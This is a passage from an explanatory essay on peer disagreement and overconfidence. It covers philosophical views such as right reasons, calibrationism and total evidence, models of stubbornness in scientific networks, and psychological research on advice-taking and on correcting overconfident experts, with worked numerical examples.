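On the right-reasons view, she should stay confident, because her instruments show that she has enough fuel. Kelly's early work on disagreement comes close to this. He imagined two worlds in which people have the same arguments for a claim, but everyone accepts it in one and people are divided in the other. He held that only the arguments bear on whether the claim is true, so the division makes no difference.

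Worsnip (2014), in *Disagreement about Disagreement?*, objects that Kelly in effect assumes that the division is mere noise. If people are fairly reliable, they are more likely to be divided about a claim when something is wrong with it. And even if their dissent is misleading, someone in the dispute can't know that.

Michael Titelbaum defends the right-reasons view with a different argument. He starts from the premise that it is irrational to hold a belief while thinking that rationality forbids it. Suppose the pilot's evidence requires her to believe that she has enough fuel, but the warning makes it rational for her to think that rationality forbids this belief. She could not then rationally hold both opinions. Titelbaum concludes that mistakes about what rationality requires are irrational, even when someone has impressive evidence for them.

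Brian Weatherson objects that conciliationism undermines itself. Christensen illustrates the problem with Connie, who is 99% confident in conciliationism, and her equal Steadman, who is 99% confident in a steadfast view. Connie conciliates and drops to about 50%. But she now gives even odds to the steadfast view, which says she should have stayed at 99%. If she averages the two views' recommendations, she goes back up to about 75%. She is then more confident in conciliationism, so she gives more weight to its recommendation of 50% and comes down to about 62%, and so on until she settles near two thirds.

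Christensen finds even this stopping point odd, because the more Connie trusts conciliationism, the more she lowers her confidence in it. He attributes this to the averaging of rules, since conciliationism alone required only her first step. A right-reasons theorist avoids the loop by denying that doubts about a correct rule change what the rule requires.

The usual complaint about the right-reasons view is that it can't guide someone who has reasoned badly without noticing. Defenders can reply by distinguishing a standard, which determines whether a belief is a good one, from a usable rule, which a person can apply with the information she has. A forecaster gets the best Brier score by always assigning 100% to whatever is going to happen. That is a sound standard of accuracy but useless as advice, and nobody thinks that bad forecasters refute it. Overconfident people who misapply the right-reasons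 view don't refute it either. But Nora wanted to know what to do with her 95%, and this defence doesn't tell her.

### Matching confidence to reliability

White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether he should regard his own and other people's opinions as an onlooker regards two thermometers, much as Christensen did with his two watches. If so, it seems he can't reasonably trust his convictions over someone else's unless he already had reason to think himself likelier to be right. (White suspects that the predicament is less bad than it looks.)

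According to **calibrationism**, a person's confidence should equal the expected reliability of her judgment. Schoenfield shows that this rule also needs an independence condition, which requires her to estimate her reliability without relying on the reasoning in question. Otherwise an overconfident pilot could accept that pilots in her condition are right half the time, repeat her calculation, and conclude that this must be one of the times they are right.

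Nora can apply the rule if she has a record. Suppose she has answered 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, and noted how sure she felt each time. Paul, who is right 75% of the time and whose errors are independent of hers, then disagrees with her. The last two columns show how confident she should be in her own answer by Bayes' rule, one starting from how sure she feels and the other from her record.

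| How sure she feels | Answers | Right | After Paul disagrees, from her feeling | After Paul disagrees, from her record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 (55%) | 33% | 29% |
| 80% | 300 | 195 (65%) | 57% | 38% |
| 95% | 400 | 300 (75%) | 86% | 50% |
| 100% | 100 | 90 (90%) | 100% | 75% |

When Nora feels 80% sure, she would keep her own answer if she started from that feeling, but she should switch to Paul's if she starts from her record. When she feels 100% sure, her confidence can't change under Bayes' rule until she corrects her starting point. Even before Paul speaks, using her record would have improved her Brier score from 0.226 to 0.202.

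The figures are only as reliable as the record. With 100 answers in the bottom row, her true rate could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. If she has no record of her own, she has to use other people's, and they may be better or worse judges than she is.

Yoaav Isaacs calls calibrationism a fallacy. People who apply it can go wrong by ignoring base rates. Suppose a doctor correctly classifies 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, and one patient in a hundred is ill. Among 1,000 patients, she will diagnose the illness in nine of the ten who have it and in 99 of the 990 who don't. Her judgments overall are right 90% of the time, but her diagnoses of illness are right only about 8% of the time.

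A calibrationist can reply that the relevant figure was always the chance that this particular verdict is correct, which is close to how Schoenfield defines expected reliability. On this view, the doctor should use 8%. In practice, she would need separate records for her positive and negative diagnoses, and perhaps for common and rare diseases too, but each further division would leave her fewer past cases to go on.

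### Schoenfield's dilemma

Schoenfield's own objection concerns which conclusion the pilot should be confident in. Suppose she learns that people in her condition are right 60% of the time. She has concluded that she has enough fuel, but she misread the evidence, which shows that she doesn't. Should she be 60% confident in her own conclusion, or in the one the evidence supports?

Schoenfield thinks rationality becomes "too cheap" if the believer should be 60% confident in her own conclusion. Schoenfield imagines having an excellent record at simple reasoning about coins in the morning after coffee. One such morning, she sees a coin land heads 100 times and concludes that tails must come next. Because her record is good, on this version of calibrationism it is rational for her to be highly confident in a conclusion that rests on the gambler's fallacy.

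A calibrationist might say that matching one's reliability is necessary for a rational belief but not sufficient. On this view, someone who has misread the evidence has no rational option. Schoenfield shows that the pilot could then reason in a strange way. Her evidence settles whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, so if she has misread it, she lacks the fuel and no level of confidence is rational for her. Losing confidence and turning back can therefore be rational for her only if she has enough fuel.

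The other version assigns the 60% confidence to whatever conclusion the evidence really supports. Horowitz and Sliwa defend this version, and Christensen leans towards it. It implies that the fallacy is irrational, but it also requires the pilot to be 60% confident that she lacks the fuel, even though she calculated that she has enough.

The result is even stranger for someone whose judgments are nearly always wrong. Schoenfield imagines being so depressed by evidence of rain that she invents silly arguments for sunshine, and so afraid of disappointment when the evidence supports sunshine that she predicts rain. An oracle tells her this after she has predicted sunshine, so she can work out that her evidence supports rain. But because her expected reliability is close to zero, this version requires her to have almost no confidence in rain, even though everything she knows supports it.

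Schoenfield suggests that calibrationism may not be a principle about which beliefs are rational. This seems the best way to understand Nora's table. Nora can look up her level of confidence in the table, but she can't find out what the evidence supports without using the judgment that is in doubt. The table gives her a sensible figure to use until someone finds her mistake. It doesn't make a bad argument good, and if a friend points out that she has committed the gambler's fallacy, her good record is no reason to ignore him.

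### Can she believe that she is usually wrong?

Nora is too sure of herself, but she is still right more often than not. It would be worse to learn that she was usually wrong. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish an unreliable faculty from an **anti-reliable** one, which tends to give wrong answers. They call a person whose beliefs on a subject are highly inaccurate an **anti-expert**, and argue that nobody can rationally believe that she herself is one.

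Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, recounts Egan and Elga's example of Professor X, a geologist who studies Professor Z's record and reasonably concludes that Z is an anti-expert in geology. Then she discovers that she is Professor Z. This discovery is evidence that her present views on geology are mistaken, so she can't simply add it to her list of facts about Z. She should change those views until she is no longer an anti-expert. Egan and Elga argue that if she keeps them, either her beliefs are incoherent or she doesn't know what they are.

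Someone who learns that her first answers to two-answer questions are wrong 70% of the time can reverse them all and be right 70% of the time. Nora can also correct her confidence from 95% to 75% and stop there, because her record is about how sure she feels before she corrects anything. But if a psychologist told her that her final confidence would always be 20 points too high, whatever corrections she made, she would go from 95% to 75%, then to 55%, and never reach a figure she could accept.

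Christensen uses a planned walk in London to show why it would be a mistake for Nora to accept that her confidence is too high and leave it there, as Elga found himself doing with his opinion of his own abilities. Christensen is 80% confident of sunshine, but thinks that when he is 80% confident, the chance of sunshine is really 60%. He is also 90% sure that his confidence is 80%. To be coherent, he must be at least 54% confident of sunshine (0.9 × 0.6) and at most 64%, which assumes that sunshine is certain if his confidence is not 80%. By staying at 80%, he disregards evidence that he accepts.

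Christensen doesn't think people must always trust their own degrees of belief, though. Suppose psychologists tell him that he may have a hidden 1-in-10,000 credence that he is the Messiah. He should still think the chance that he is the Messiah is below one in a million, even supposing that he does have this credence. He can coherently distrust it because he thinks he probably doesn't have it. Nora can't distrust her confidence for that reason, because she knows that she feels 95% sure.

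Egan and Elga's proof also assumes that a rational person is certain what her own beliefs are. Christensen rejects this because even a perfectly rational person must allow that she might be mistaken about herself. He still accepts their main point, that a coherent person who knows her own beliefs well can't think they are very inaccurate.

Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, replies that real people are sometimes more rational for thinking themselves anti-experts. For example, a manager's strong first impressions of job applicants might usually be wrong. If she can't get rid of these impressions, believing that they are usually wrong may make her rely on test scores instead. She would then choose better applicants than if she trusted her impressions. Her beliefs would still conflict, though, so the example doesn't show that Egan and Elga are wrong about coherence.

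### Between the evidence and the record

Kelly (2010) later adopted the less extreme **total evidence view**, according to which the right response to disagreement depends on both the original evidence and the higher-order evidence that other people's opinions provide. A peer's dissent usually requires some loss of confidence, but how much depends partly on who judged the original evidence correctly.

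Kelly objects that the equal weight view lets people make an unreasonable belief reasonable just by holding it. Suppose the evidence in a trial makes guilt 30% likely, but two jurors misread it and become 80% and 90% confident. If they split the difference, they will be 85% confident, and the evidence will have played no part in the result. On Kelly's view, the evidence still counts, so 85% is too high.

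This standard is better than the early view, because ground control's warning is plainly evidence of something. Schoenfield notes that a view like Kelly's might require the pilot to lose some confidence, but not to drop to 50%. The standard is no easier to use, though, because Kelly gives no formula for combining the two kinds of evidence, and the jurors can't correct for misreading the trial evidence if they don't know they misread it. Kelly could fairly answer that evidence seldom comes with exact weights. But someone who knows that her confidence runs too high still has to decide how far to lower it, and she is likely to lower it too little.

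Worsnip tries to say more precisely when each side should give way. He distinguishes how reliable I think someone is from how easily new evidence would change that estimate. I may rate a stranger as highly as an old friend, but my estimate of the stranger may be easier to change because I have almost no evidence for it. **Net resilience** is how much harder it is to change my estimate of my own reliability than my estimate of the other person's. Worsnip thinks I should mostly lower my opinion of the other person when net resilience is high, and mostly lower my confidence in my answer when it is low.

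His examples are at opposite ends of this scale. At a conference he meets David, who seems as sensible as any other philosopher until he says that disguised lizards run the world's governments. Worsnip knows little about David, so he should think David less reliable and not move towards David's view. In a version of Christensen's restaurant bill case, Worsnip knows from many past occasions that his friend Cat is as good at arithmetic as he is, so when they reach different figures he should become much less confident in his own.

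Worsnip adapts a calculation of White's to show why a disagreement can count against the person one knows less about. Suppose I know that I am right 90% of the time, while my opponent is equally likely to be someone who is right 85%, 90% or 95% of the time. If I answer 1,000 two-answer questions against each kind of opponent, and our errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Opponent's reliability | Disagreements | I am right |
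|---|---|---|
| 85% | 220 | 135 |
| 90% | 180 | 90 |
| 95% | 140 | 45 |
| Total | 540 | 270 |

Disagreements are most common with the weakest opponents, so after a disagreement I should lower my estimate of my opponent's reliability slightly, from 90% to about 89%. In this case, the disagreement is evidence that I am the better judge, although Elga called it absurd to treat a disagreement that way.

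White thinks I should still go to 50% on the disputed question. Worsnip finds this bizarre, since I now think my opponent is less reliable than I am. He argues that I should work out my confidence from the lower estimate. But the table supports White, because I am right in exactly half of the 540 disagreements. I lowered my estimate because of this disagreement, so using the lower estimate to settle it would count the disagreement twice. My new opinion of my opponent matters only in our next disagreement, when I could be about 52% confident that I am right.

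Worsnip is right to dismiss David, and their difference in reliability explains why without any need for net resilience. If one philosopher in a thousand believes absurd things about governments, and Worsnip has only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about the lizards, the two were never equally reliable on this question. By Bayes' rule, Worsnip should remain about 99.9% confident.

Worsnip also expects net resilience to be positive in most disputes, because people usually have much better evidence about their own record than about anyone else's. The research on overconfidence makes this doubtful. People who have never kept track of how often they are right may be very sure of their own reliability without much evidence for it. Worsnip acknowledges in a note that someone who starts with the wrong estimates can follow his norm correctly and still end up with a level of confidence she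 ought not to have.

### Judging the policy instead of the belief

If 100 pilots calculate that they have enough fuel and then hear ground control's warning, about 50 of them are wrong. If all 100 fly on, those 50 run out of fuel over the sea. It is clearly better for all of them to land, although about half don't need to.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio uses this sort of contrast to explain why the pilot seems unreasonable if she ignores the warning, even when her calculation was sound. Her belief may still fit her evidence, and may even be knowledge. But keeping it shows a bad disposition, because she would also have kept it if she had miscalculated.

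One difficulty is that a disposition can be described in several ways. Keeping a belief after calculating correctly sounds like an excellent habit, but the pilot has it only if she would not also have kept her belief after calculating wrongly. Researchers can test what people would do in both cases, as they did when they gave students false feedback about their ability to spot real suicide notes.

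Dallmann argues that obstinacy can be a better policy for people with limited minds. Reopening a question takes time and attention that could go to another one. Suppose Nora has a free hour. She can recheck an old answer, which would reveal any mistake, or work on a new question, which would raise her chance of getting it right from 60% to 75%. If her old answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, she should work on the new question, because 15 points is the larger gain, but if that chance is 25%, she should recheck.

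Nora would make the wrong choice if she went by how sure she feels. A policy of obstinacy therefore works badly if people use their feeling of certainty to decide which questions to leave closed. They could instead use their record, or how much harm a mistake would do. Nora can also leave a question closed and still lower her confidence from 95% to the 75% given in a table, which takes only a moment even if she has no time to redo her reasoning.

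Barry Lam argues that it is sometimes rational to keep one's opinion when a peer disagrees, rather than split the difference. He also compared the results of the two policies and found that splitting the difference generally makes people worse calibrated, but always improves their Brier scores if those scores were equal to begin with.

An example shows how both can be true. Two forecasters consider 1,000 events, half of which will happen. Each gives every event a probability of either 80% or 20%. Both are perfectly calibrated, and their errors are independent. Averaging their forecasts gives the following results.

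| Their forecasts | Events | Average forecast | Share that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 340 | 80% | 94% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 320 | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 340 | 20% | 6% |

Each person was perfectly calibrated alone, but their average is not, because it doesn't become more confident when they agree, as it should. Averaging still improves the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.13, and all of that gain comes from the 320 cases where they disagreed. Someone who chose between averaging and standing firm by calibration alone would stand firm and be less accurate.

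Averaging two different forecasts improves on their average Brier score even if neither forecaster is calibrated. For any two forecasts, the squared error of their average equals the average of their squared errors, minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. If two overconfident people are each 95% sure of opposite answers, the gap between their forecasts is 0.9, so moving to 50% lowers their average score by about 0.20.

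This is a strong argument for compromise between people whose past scores are equal. But Nora can't use it to find out whether Paul's past scores equal hers, and a much better forecaster can lose accuracy by averaging her forecasts with those of a worse one.

### Support, rules and blame

Some of these philosophers seem to disagree because they are asking different questions about the same person. One may be asking which belief her evidence supports, another which rule a fallible person should follow, and another whether she deserves blame. The answers can differ, as they do in four invented cases, each about a different pilot who has calculated that she has enough fuel.

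| Pilot | Her calculation | What she does | Does the evidence support her belief? | Does she follow a good rule? | Does she deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | Right | Ignores the warning and flies on | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Beth | Wrong | Ignores the warning and flies on | No | No | Yes |
| Clare | Right | Goes to 50% and lands | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Dora | Wrong | Flies on, because a broken radio kept the warning from her | No | Yes | No |

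On the right-reasons view, Alma's belief fits her evidence, and Clare has abandoned a belief that fit hers. Calibrationists think Clare was right to give up her belief and Alma was wrong to keep hers, because the warning changed how confident each of them should be. But both sides can agree that Clare followed the better rule, since a pilot who hears the warning can't tell whether she is in Alma's position or Beth's.

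Blame depends more on what a person could have known and done. If lack of oxygen had left Alma unable to understand the warning, she would have an excuse, although flying on would be just as dangerous. If a police officer's remark raised an eyewitness's confidence, she also has an excuse, because she probably didn't notice the effect. The finance executives have less of an excuse, since they had repeatedly seen the market land outside their ranges. Nora could plead ignorance only until she counted her answers.

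## Can a group do well when its members are overconfident and slow to yield?

Some philosophers think that stubbornness can make a group more accurate while making the stubborn person less accurate. They reason that a scientist who sticks to an unpopular theory may help her colleagues even if she is wrong, because somebody has to test it. Stubbornness doesn't help in every case, such as when a pilot refuses to recheck her fuel.

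Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates this with phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought things released when they burned. He imagines that on 23 April 1787 an experiment by Lavoisier tipped the evidence from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against. If every chemist had simply followed the evidence, they would all have changed sides as soon as they heard. Kitcher thinks anyone running the whole community would call this a bad use of chemists and, with the evidence so close, would want some of them working on each theory.

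He is grateful for the "stubborn minority" who keep troubled theories alive. Although calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, a few geologists in the 1920s and 1930s, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift, which other geologists eventually accepted.

Kitcher also works out how a community should divide itself between two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. In an example with invented numbers, 20 chemists choose between two methods, at most one of which can succeed. The first has a 50% chance if enough people use it, and the second has a 40% chance. Each extra chemist adds less than the one before, with n chemists giving a method 1 − e^(−0.2n) of its full chance. If all 20 use the first method, the community has a 49% chance of success. If 11 use the first and nine use the second, the chance is 78%.

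The community doesn't need stubborn people to get close to this result. Suppose there is a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist on the crowded method can then improve her chance of winning by switching to the other one. With these numbers, 12 chemists settle on the first method and eight on the second, which gives the community a 77% chance of success. The eight don't have to believe that the second method is better to choose it.

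### Zollman's model

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is. Zollman (2007) used a model by two economists to study scientists who have to find this out from their own and each other's results. In a later version, they choose between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 49.9% of the time:

1. Each scientist starts with a random estimate of how well each treatment works.
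2. She gives the treatment she thinks better to 1,000 patients.
3. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
4. She revises her estimates by Bayes' rule and starts again.

Scientists get new results only for treatments that somebody is using. If they overrate the worse treatment and use it, they will discover the mistake from their patients' results. But if they all give up the better one after some unlucky results, they may never find out that they were wrong.

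Zollman thinks something like this happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. On Zollman's account, most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Warren and Marshall revived it about thirty years later.

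Strong starting beliefs can prevent this. Suppose two scientists both estimate that patients recover 50% of the time on the better treatment and 49.5% of the time on the worse one. One is only as confident in her estimates as if she had seen four patients, and the other is as confident as if she had seen 6,000. They then see a trial in which only 480 of 1,000 patients recover on the better treatment. A result that bad or worse happens about one time in nine. The first scientist lowers her estimate for the better treatment to 48.0% and switches to the worse one. The second lowers hers to 49.7% and keeps using the better treatment, so her colleagues keep getting results from it.

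If the second scientist hasn't really seen 6,000 patients, she is overprecise, because she is about 90% sure, without evidence, that the true rate is within roughly one percentage point of 50%. But her error protects the group from a misleading trial.

Sparse communication can protect it too. Zollman arranged some groups of scientists in a ring, where each saw only two neighbours' results. When the scientists started with weak beliefs, these groups found the better treatment more often than groups where everyone saw all the results. When they started with very strong beliefs, the fully connected groups did best, and the rings did worse than they had with weak beliefs. Stubborn scientists need many results to change their minds, and they see few in a ring. Many of these groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

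### Ignoring unwelcome results

*Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) models scientists who have weak starting beliefs but tend to ignore colleagues' results that surprise them. A scientist accepts a result with probability λ^t, where λ is how likely she thought that result was and t is the strength of her bias. If she thought it 10% likely, she accepts it 56% of the time when t is 0.25 and 18% of the time when t is 0.75.

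The more biased groups settled on the better treatment more often, because members who preferred it were harder to discourage. These groups also took longer to agree. Without bias, every group agreed within 10,000 rounds, but with the strongest bias, up to 5% of groups still hadn't agreed after 30,000.

Part of the benefit may come from ignoring colleagues in general, as the scientists in Zollman's ring have to, rather than from the bias itself. With 1,000 patients, even the single most likely result has only about a 2.5% chance of occurring, so at the mildest setting a scientist ignores about 60% of the results that fit her beliefs best. Ignoring colleagues in general can't explain the whole benefit, though, because Gabriel and O'Connor found the same pattern when their scientists considered only which treatment a result favoured.

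More bias isn't always better. In Gabriel and O'Connor's model, some groups split permanently into two camps when scientists rejected every sufficiently surprising result instead of occasionally accepting one. Gabriel and O'Connor warn that their model may not describe real groups. However, *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, by Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, reports a benefit from moderate bias with a different learning rule.

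### When does stubbornness help?

These benefits appear when the problem is hard. Bias does little for groups whose problem is easy, since most of them find the better treatment anyway. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) challenged Zollman's result on this point, reporting that the advantage of sparse communication can disappear when the success rates or the size of the network change.

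Stubbornness also does more harm when the treatments differ more. If they differ by 0.1 percentage points, a doctor who uses the worse one on 1,000 patients loses about one recovery. If they differ by ten points, she loses about 100, and her colleagues hardly need her results. A community that doesn't yet know which treatment is better usually doesn't know how much they differ either, so it can't easily tell whether it should welcome stubborn members. Zollman (2025) himself now concludes that the structure of a network has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe.

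Communities can also keep several options open in other ways. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compare five ways to stop a group from settling too early, and strong starting beliefs are only one of them. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, prefer methods such as having funding bodies spread money across different lines of research, which lets scientists follow the evidence while somebody still tests the less popular theory.

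Another problem is that the scientists in these models start with randomly different opinions. Stubbornness can keep a good option under test only if somebody already favours it. In an experiment in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), groups whose first estimates leaned further in one direction earned less and made larger errors, even after the researchers allowed for each person's own bias. The finance executives' ranges were too narrow on average, so making them more stubborn would only have preserved an error that most of them shared.

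### Arguing for a view without believing it

The psychologists Mercier and Sperber argue that confirmation bias is useful when people argue. Someone who favours a plan easily finds reasons for it, and an opponent easily finds reasons against it, so if they compare arguments, neither has to research both sides. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) sets out two conditions for this division of labour: people must disagree, and they must share an interest in the truth. Like-minded people often fail to check each other's arguments, so the same bias can lead them to bad decisions.

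This defends a biased search for arguments, but not refusing to be moved by them. If neither person yields to a better argument, the group gains nothing from dividing the work. Cardiff University's *How should we live our intellectual lives?* warns that highly biased opponents may end up further apart, and recommends open-minded judges, moderators or juries. The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that a bias towards a chosen conclusion can make a scientific community more reliable even when it harms the scientist's own thinking.

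The philosophers Zach Barnett and Will Fleisher have each proposed that people can get the benefit without the harm by defending views without believing them. Barnett thinks philosophers can sincerely put forward the view that seems right to them when they set aside other people's disagreement. Fleisher calls his version *endorsement*. To endorse a theory is to commit to developing and defending it, and this commitment can be rational because it is good for inquiry.

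The answer a group member should advocate can differ from the one she should believe. Suppose the five members of a quiz team are each right 70% of the time on two-answer questions, and their errors are independent. If everyone votes for her own answer, the majority is right 84% of the time. If everyone copies the first person to speak, the team is right only 70% of the time. A member who is outvoted three to two should then be only 30% confident in her own answer, but she was still right to vote for it, because the team does best when each vote reflects a separate judgment.

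Kitcher considers a similar distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it. He points out that someone who cares only about having true beliefs herself has little reason to work on a theory that is probably false, but she gains a reason once she cares about what the whole community will discover. One risk is that a scientist who spends years defending a theory may talk herself into believing it.

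### Two heads

Two people who have to decide today can't wait for thousands of trials to correct their mistakes. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) asked each member of a pair to judge which of two brief displays contained a patch of slightly higher contrast. If the two disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer.

The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, or how reliably they detected small differences in contrast, and compared several theories of what partners tell each other. The table, in which higher values are better, applies their formulas to a pair whose better member has a sensitivity of 1.

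| Weaker member's sensitivity | Pair tosses a coin over disagreements | Pair shares confidence | Pair shares all the visual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

The results matched the confidence-sharing column best. Fifteen pairs of similar ability did better together than their better members did alone. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly made the display harder for one partner to see. On average, these unequal pairs did no better than their better member, and most of those with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 did worse.

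In the model, this happens because partners treat equal confidence as equally good evidence, whoever expresses it, so a weak observer gets too much influence. The impaired partners in the experiment also didn't know they were impaired, so they may have been overconfident.

Pairs gained when they could talk, even if they never learned the correct answer. When they could tell each other only their answers, they gained nothing, even though they learned the correct answer each time.

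The same formula implies that a pair can choose better when both members overstate their confidence equally than when one overstates more than the other. In the formula, confidence is the strength of a person's impression relative to the noise in her vision. If two equally able partners both exaggerate this threefold, they still choose as well as they would without exaggerating, because the exaggerations cancel out when they compare. They do end up too sure of their joint answer. If only one exaggerates threefold and the other accepts her stated confidence, their gain over working alone falls from 41% to 26%.

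Confidence misleads even honest pairs on questions that most people get wrong. Bownds (2012) describes a study by the psychologist Koriat, who paired people only on paper, without any conversation, and took the surer member's answer each time. This reproduced the benefit of working in pairs. But people tend to feel surer of answers that most others would also give, so on questions the majority got wrong, the surer member's answers were worse than the better individual's.

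Suppose 70% of people get a trick question wrong. In 100 random pairs, both partners will be wrong in 49 and right in 9, and they will disagree in 42. If the mistaken partner is surer in 30 of those disagreements, following the surer partner gives 21 right answers across all 100 pairs. Picking one partner at random would give 30.

People also misjudge how much weight a partner's opinion deserves. Mahmoodi and colleagues reported in 2015 that the weaker member of a pair gave the partner's opinion too little weight and so stood firm too often, while the better member gave it too much and yielded too easily. This continued even when participants could see a running score and earned money for weighting opinions correctly.

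A group therefore needs its members to report their confidence accurately when it has to decide, even if it also needs some of them to keep exploring unpopular options. The eight chemists on Kitcher's second method, for example, can keep working on it while telling everyone that the first is more promising. Nora can likewise keep testing her answer after Paul disagrees. Her tests are useful to other people, but that isn't evidence that her answer is right, so it gives her no reason to stay 95% sure of it.

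## How do practitioners correct experts who are too sure?

Paul's opinion can't improve Nora's answer if she ignores it, and people usually make too little use of advice. Psychologists, including Sah and colleagues, measure this by how far people move their own estimates towards an adviser's. Someone who starts at 100, hears 200 and moves to 130 has given the advice a weight of 30%. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call the habit of giving other people's opinions too little weight **egocentric discounting**.

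*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 37% of the way towards an adviser's opinion when they had no indication of the adviser's quality, 32% when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, and 48% when it suggested good advice. Under the equal weight view, a peer's opinion should get 50%, so people gave even advisers who sounded good slightly less weight than they should give a peer.

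Few people move 37% of the way toward the adviser's estimate, though. Soll and Larrick reported in 2009 that people often choose one of the two estimates instead of combining them. If five people in a group of ten keep their own estimate, three go halfway and two adopt the adviser's, the average move is 35%, although nobody moved by that amount.

Having more advisers doesn't help as much as it should. According to Yaniv and colleagues (2012), people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. Someone with eight advisers as able as she is should give their opinions a combined weight of 89%.

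Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, start from the idea that people discount advice because they know more of the reasons for their own judgment than for the adviser's. Discounting advice may also be sensible outside the laboratory. According to *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, part of a thesis, participants in advice experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but trusting people too much in real life can be very harmful.

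### Why averaging helps

Suppose a bridge is 300 metres long. Anna guesses 240 metres and Ben guesses 340, so she is 60 metres out and he is 40. The average of their guesses is 290, which is only 10 metres out. If Anna gives Ben's guess the usual 37% weight, her revised guess is 277, which is 23 metres out.

Averaging works so well here because the two guesses fall on either side of the truth. Suppose instead that both are too high, with Anna guessing 320 metres and Ben 380 when the true figure is 300. Their average, 350, is 50 metres out, which is worse than Anna's error of 20 but exactly midway between hers and Ben's error of 80. So in the long run, averaging does no worse than picking one of them at random, and it does better whenever their guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth.

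In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll found that many people wrongly think the average of several estimates can be no more accurate than the average judge. Fewer participants made this mistake when they could easily see that the estimates fell on both sides of the truth. Averaging does little to correct experts who share a bias, because their estimates will usually err in the same direction.

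### Changing the expert

One remedy is to show experts how often they are right. In a 1980 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of this came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some similar tasks and not at all to others.

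Training may work better when it uses the kind of problem the expert faces at work. Russo and Schoemaker described in 1992 how the oil company Shell dealt with overconfident new geologists. When the geologists gave wells a 40% chance of producing oil, only one or two in ten did. The company gave them past cases, asked for probabilities and then told them what the drilling had found. Afterwards, about four in ten of the wells they gave a 40% chance produced oil. This is a company's success story and not a controlled trial, but it shows how past cases can give geologists dozens of results in a week, when they may wait years for results from their own wells.

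Another remedy is to have the expert **consider the opposite** by looking for reasons she might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1980 that people became better calibrated when they wrote down reasons against the answer they had chosen. Writing down reasons in its favour made no difference, presumably because they had already thought of those. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston found that telling people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair.

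Considering alternatives can help professionals too. In 1988, Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and told some of them the correct diagnosis. Those who were told overestimated how likely they would have thought it beforehand, but by less if they first had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis. The exercise shouldn't be too demanding, however. When Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people for ten ways an event could have turned out differently, the task was so hard that the actual outcome came to seem more inevitable.

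Both remedies leave the expert to correct herself. She has to believe that the lesson applies to her, remember it when she feels sure, and lower her confidence enough. The finance executives, for example, barely widened their ranges after a miss.

### Asking someone else

An overconfident doctor may not ask for a second opinion, but she can still get one if somebody else arranges it. In a 2013 study, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 doctors descriptions of easy and difficult cases. The doctors diagnosed 55% of the easy cases correctly and 6% of the difficult ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. They also requested fewer further tests when they were more confident.

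In a 2017 study of 286 patients whose doctors had referred them to the Mayo Clinic, the clinic's final diagnosis was clearly different from the original in 21% of cases and confirmed it in 12%. In the rest, the clinic refined the original diagnosis. Referred patients tend to have puzzling illnesses, so diagnoses would probably change less often in routine cases. The researchers also assumed the clinic's diagnosis was correct, though second doctors make mistakes too.

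The two doctors should also be about equally good. Kurvers and colleagues (2016) combined independent diagnoses of breast and skin cancer and found that groups beat their best member only when the members were similarly accurate, much as Bahrami's pairs did. A second doctor who reads the first one's conclusion before examining the patient may simply agree with it.

Structured elicitation applies the same idea to a panel. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes the **IDEA protocol** (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first research the question and give their own estimates. They then discuss the estimates and make a second one each, and the organisers combine the second estimates by a formula. The experts don't have to agree, so nobody has to give in.

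Organisers can also word the questions to reduce overprecision. Users of the IDEA protocol often ask an expert for a low figure, a high figure and a best guess, and then ask how sure she is that the truth lies in the range, instead of fixing the level of confidence in advance. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tried this with ecologists and public-health experts in 2010. Adjusted to a common confidence level of 80%, the experts' ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but far better than the executives' 36%.

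A formula that lets experts set the weight of their own judgments gives more influence to the overconfident ones, and *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* notes that women have tended to rate their own expertise lower than men rate theirs.

### Cooke's classical model

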